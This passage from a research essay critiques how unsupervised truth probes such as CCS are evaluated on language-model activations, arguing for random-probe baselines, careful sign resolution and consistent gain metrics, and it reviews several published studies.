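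These choices inflate accuracy even for pure guessing. On 400 test questions, sign resolution alone gives an average accuracy of 52 per cent. Choosing the best of 32 layers as well raises it to about 56 per cent, and also choosing among ten prompts and ten seeds at each layer raises it to about 59 per cent. These figures assume that every combination makes independent errors. Neighbouring layers usually make similar errors, so the real inflation would be smaller.

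A report should state how many labelled questions were used to make each choice and whether any came from the test set. It should also state which method the choice favoured, since a layer chosen for CCS may not suit random probes. A second comparison, in which the layer is chosen separately for each method using the same labelled questions, would show whether this affects the results.

### Comparing the best with the best

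Suppose a researcher trains ten probes, uses labels to keep the most accurate one, and reports its accuracy as 95 per cent. In the idealised case where the accuracies of random probes are evenly spread, their mean is 75 per cent, so training appears to add 20 points.

Ten random draws divide the range from 50 to 100 into eleven gaps, which are equal on average. The best draw lies one gap below 100, so its expected accuracy is

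$$100 - \frac{50}{11} \approx 95.5$$

An untrained probe selected from ten in the same way would do as well as the trained one. The right baseline for a best-of-ten method is therefore the best of ten random probes, averaged over many sets of ten. The expected best is 87.5 per cent with three random probes and 99.5 per cent with a hundred.

The same principle applies when the method selects its run by loss, as CCS does. The researcher can compute the CCS loss of ten untrained probes, keep the one with the lowest loss, and repeat this many times. The average score of the kept probes shows how much selection by loss achieves without training, and any further gain from the trained probe comes from optimisation. Alternatively, the researcher can skip selection and compare the mean over trained seeds with the mean over random draws.

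### Choosing the sign on separate questions

Choosing a probe's sign on the test set guarantees a score of at least 50 per cent. The score can fall below that if the sign is chosen on separate questions, because the sign that works on those questions may be wrong for the test set. A user would face the same risk, so separate questions give a more realistic score.

When both sets contain the same kind of question, a few labels are enough. Take the idealised case again, and let the researcher choose the sign that gets most of $m$ separate questions right, where $m$ is odd. The average accuracy of a random probe is then

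$$75 - \frac{25}{m+2}$$

per cent. One labelled question gives 66.7 per cent, three give 70, and eleven give 73.1, so most of the gain from sign resolution takes very few labels.

The loss mainly affects weak probes. With eleven questions, a probe that is right 60 per cent of the time with its better sign gets the wrong sign in about a quarter of cases and averages 55 per cent. A probe that is right 90 per cent of the time almost never gets the wrong sign. Choosing the sign on the test set therefore inflates the accuracy of random probes more than that of accurate trained ones, and choosing it on separate questions can slightly widen the gap between them.

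The difference can be much larger when the two sets contain different kinds of question. Mallen and colleagues usually chose the sign on the training questions, but when they trained CCS and PCA on all questions, they used Alice's correct labels to choose it. Their rules also differed slightly between probes. They required an AUROC of at least 0.5 for random probes, but for CCS and PCA they fitted a curve that converts scores into probabilities. They note that the two rules occasionally give opposite signs. Using one rule for every probe would remove this inconsistency.

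Burns and colleagues propose finding the sign without labels by joining two statements that the probe puts on opposite sides. The combined statement should be false if they are joined with "and" and true if they are joined with "or".

One pair would be an unreliable guide to the probe's sign, but a majority vote over many pairs can be reliable. Suppose a probe separates true from false with 70 per cent accuracy, including on joined statements, and half of the original statements are true. If its errors are independent, the probe will put an "and" statement on the false side about 62 per cent of the time. A majority vote over 101 such statements would then give the right sign about 99 per cent of the time.

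The proposal does not address a problem with normalisation. Nearly all of the "and" statements should be false, so subtracting their group means would remove most of the signal that the vote needs. Normalising a balanced mixture of "and" and "or" statements together would preserve it.

### Three ways to state a gain

Let $r$ be the random mean, $a$ the method's accuracy and $c$ the supervised ceiling, all in per cent. The gain over random probes can take three forms:

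- points over the random mean, $a - r$;
- the cut in error, $(a - r)/(100 - r)$;
- the share of the gap to the ceiling closed, $(a - r)/(c - r)$.

On a single dataset, all three put the methods in the same order, because $r$ and $c$ are the same for every method. Averaging the ratios over several datasets can change the order. The following scores are invented.

| Dataset | Random mean (%) | Method A (%) | Method B (%) | Ceiling (%) |
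|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 80 | 95 | 86 | 99 |
| Topics | 55 | 65 | 78 | 80 |

| Average over the two datasets | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Points over the random mean | 12.5 | 14.5 |
| Cut in error | 49% | 41% |
| Share of the gap closed | 59% | 62% |

Method B gains more points and closes more of the gap, but method A removes a larger share of the random probes' error. Random probes have an error of only 20 per cent on reviews, so A's 15-point gain removes three quarters of it. Their error on topics is much larger, and B's 23-point gain removes about half of it.

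Averaging the accuracies before computing the ratios removes the disagreement. B then leads on all three measures because the methods again share one random mean and one ceiling. Its lead does not make B the better choice for someone who only needs to classify reviews.

Points are the most useful figure to lead with, because the contributions of the data format, the search and the loss can be added. The cut in error is more relevant when each mistake has serious consequences. The share of the gap shows how much room for improvement remains, but like performance gap recovered (PGR), it becomes unstable when its two reference scores are close. Readers can compute all three from a table of $r$, $a$ and $c$ for every dataset.

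### What published studies compare

Roger reported the high scores of random probes in 2023, and some later studies added them as a baseline. The table below covers seven papers on truth probes and related methods. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) is the most recent of these to propose a new CCS-based method. A dash means that a paper's main comparisons don't include random probes, although an appendix may.

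| Study | Year | Random probes | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fry and colleagues | 2023 | Average of ten | PCA, supervised probe |
| Farquhar and colleagues | 2023 | 50 | PCA, k-means, logistic regression |
| Mallen and colleagues | 2023 | Ten million, but on a different activation from CCS | PCA, several supervised probes, model output |
| Laurito and colleagues | 2024 | – | PCA, logistic regression |
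| *Truth-value judgment in language models* | 2024 | – | A variant of CCS, two supervised probes, model output |
| Canavan and colleagues | 2026 | Yes, on the same pairs as CCS | PCA, easy-to-hard probe, supervised probe, several prompting methods |
| Sadiekh and colleagues | 2026 | – | Texts with a meaningless word in place of "not" |

These seven papers are a small sample relevant to the topic, so we can't use them to estimate how often published gains across the field disappear against random probes. None of the papers counts this systematically.

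Canavan and colleagues come closest to the full procedure. Their prompting baselines include examples with random labels, and they use correct labels from the target task to set an upper limit for both prompts and probes. When they train supervised probes on examples from only one class, they also select the sign of those probes the same way they do for random probes.

#### Polarity-aware CCS

Sadiekh and colleagues used CCS to study whether models distinguish harmful statements from safe ones. They paired a safe statement, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", with a harmful one on the same subject. They completed each statement with "Yes" and "No", giving four texts. They tested 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters and averaged the results of ten CCS runs at each layer.

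Write $p_S^+$ and $p_S^-$ for the probabilities that the probe assigns to the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and $p_H^+$ and $p_H^-$ for those of the harmful one. The first of their two measures, the contradiction index, is

$$\text{CI} = p_S^+\,p_H^+ + p_S^-\,p_H^-$$

It is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The second, polar consistency, is

$$\text{PC} = \tfrac12\left[(p_S^+ - p_H^-)^2 + (p_S^- - p_H^+)^2\right]\operatorname{sign}(p_S^+ - p_H^+)\,\operatorname{sign}(p_H^- - p_S^-)$$

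It is near zero when accepting one statement goes with rejecting the other, and negative when the "Yes" and "No" versions favour different statements.

Baselines would help in interpreting both measures. A perfect probe has a polar consistency of 0 and a contradiction index of 0. A probe that assigns 0.5 to everything also has a polar consistency of 0, but its contradiction index is 0.5. Among the larger models, at layers with at least 75 per cent accuracy, the median polar consistency was 0.055 and the median contradiction index was 0.410, which is closer to the uninformative probe's 0.5 than to the ideal of 0.

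The sign of a CCS probe is arbitrary, and reversing it turns apparent belief in the safe statements into apparent belief in the harmful ones while leaving polar consistency unchanged. Sadiekh and colleagues interpret high probabilities for harmful statements as evidence that the model believes them, but supporting a claim about the model's beliefs would require first fixing the sign on other statements.

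The main control replaces "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". On larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 on average, compared with 0.030 and 0.073 for rephrasing the statements. The measures therefore respond to "not" itself and not just to an extra word. The control does not test whether training the probe matters, because removing the contrast in meaning would also change the scores of random probes.

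The analysis of this control uses labels to filter the results, including only those with at least 62.5 per cent accuracy. On the mixed and "not" datasets, 52.4 per cent of layers in the larger models passed, compared with 19 per cent in the smaller ones. In the Gaussian model, if the safe–harmful distinction accounted for a tenth of the variance, about a third of individual random probes would pass. Averages over ten runs would pass less often, but we could only learn how strict the threshold is by testing random probes on the same activations.

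### When a weak probe is still useful

Average accuracy may be the wrong standard for all these comparisons. Mallen and colleagues note that a less accurate probe can still help if its errors differ from those of other sources.

Suppose people answer 900 of 1,000 true-or-false questions correctly, and a trained probe is right 70 per cent of the time, with errors independent of theirs. The probe disagrees with people on 340 questions, which include 70 of the 100 human errors. Checking 340 questions at random would find about 34. Checking the disagreements therefore finds about twice as many errors, even though the probe is much less accurate than the people.

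A random probe can offer much of the same benefit. If it is right 65 per cent of the time, again with independent errors, checking 340 of its disagreements would find about 58 human errors. The trained probe finds 12 more, so training accounts for 12 of the 36 errors it finds beyond random checking.

Independence is also a strong assumption. A probe that has learned what people believe could be right on most questions and still agree with every human mistake, so it would find none. But a trained probe that barely beats random probes on average could beat them clearly on the questions people get wrong. The objection is a good reason not to discard a method just because its average gain is small, but the method's defenders need to measure how many errors both it and random probes catch for a given number of checks.

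Mallen and colleagues provide some evidence that probes that are weak at identifying correct answers can still help detect when a model is answering as Bob. They combined each probe's outputs from all layers and measured how much these differed from its usual outputs on Alice's easy questions. CCS achieved an AUROC of 0.90 and PCA 0.91, although both had reached only 0.71 at identifying correct answers to Bob's hard questions. Supervised probes scored between 0.92 and 0.95, so the unsupervised ones had no advantage. The published comparison has no random probes, and random directions might also detect the change of name from Alice to Bob.
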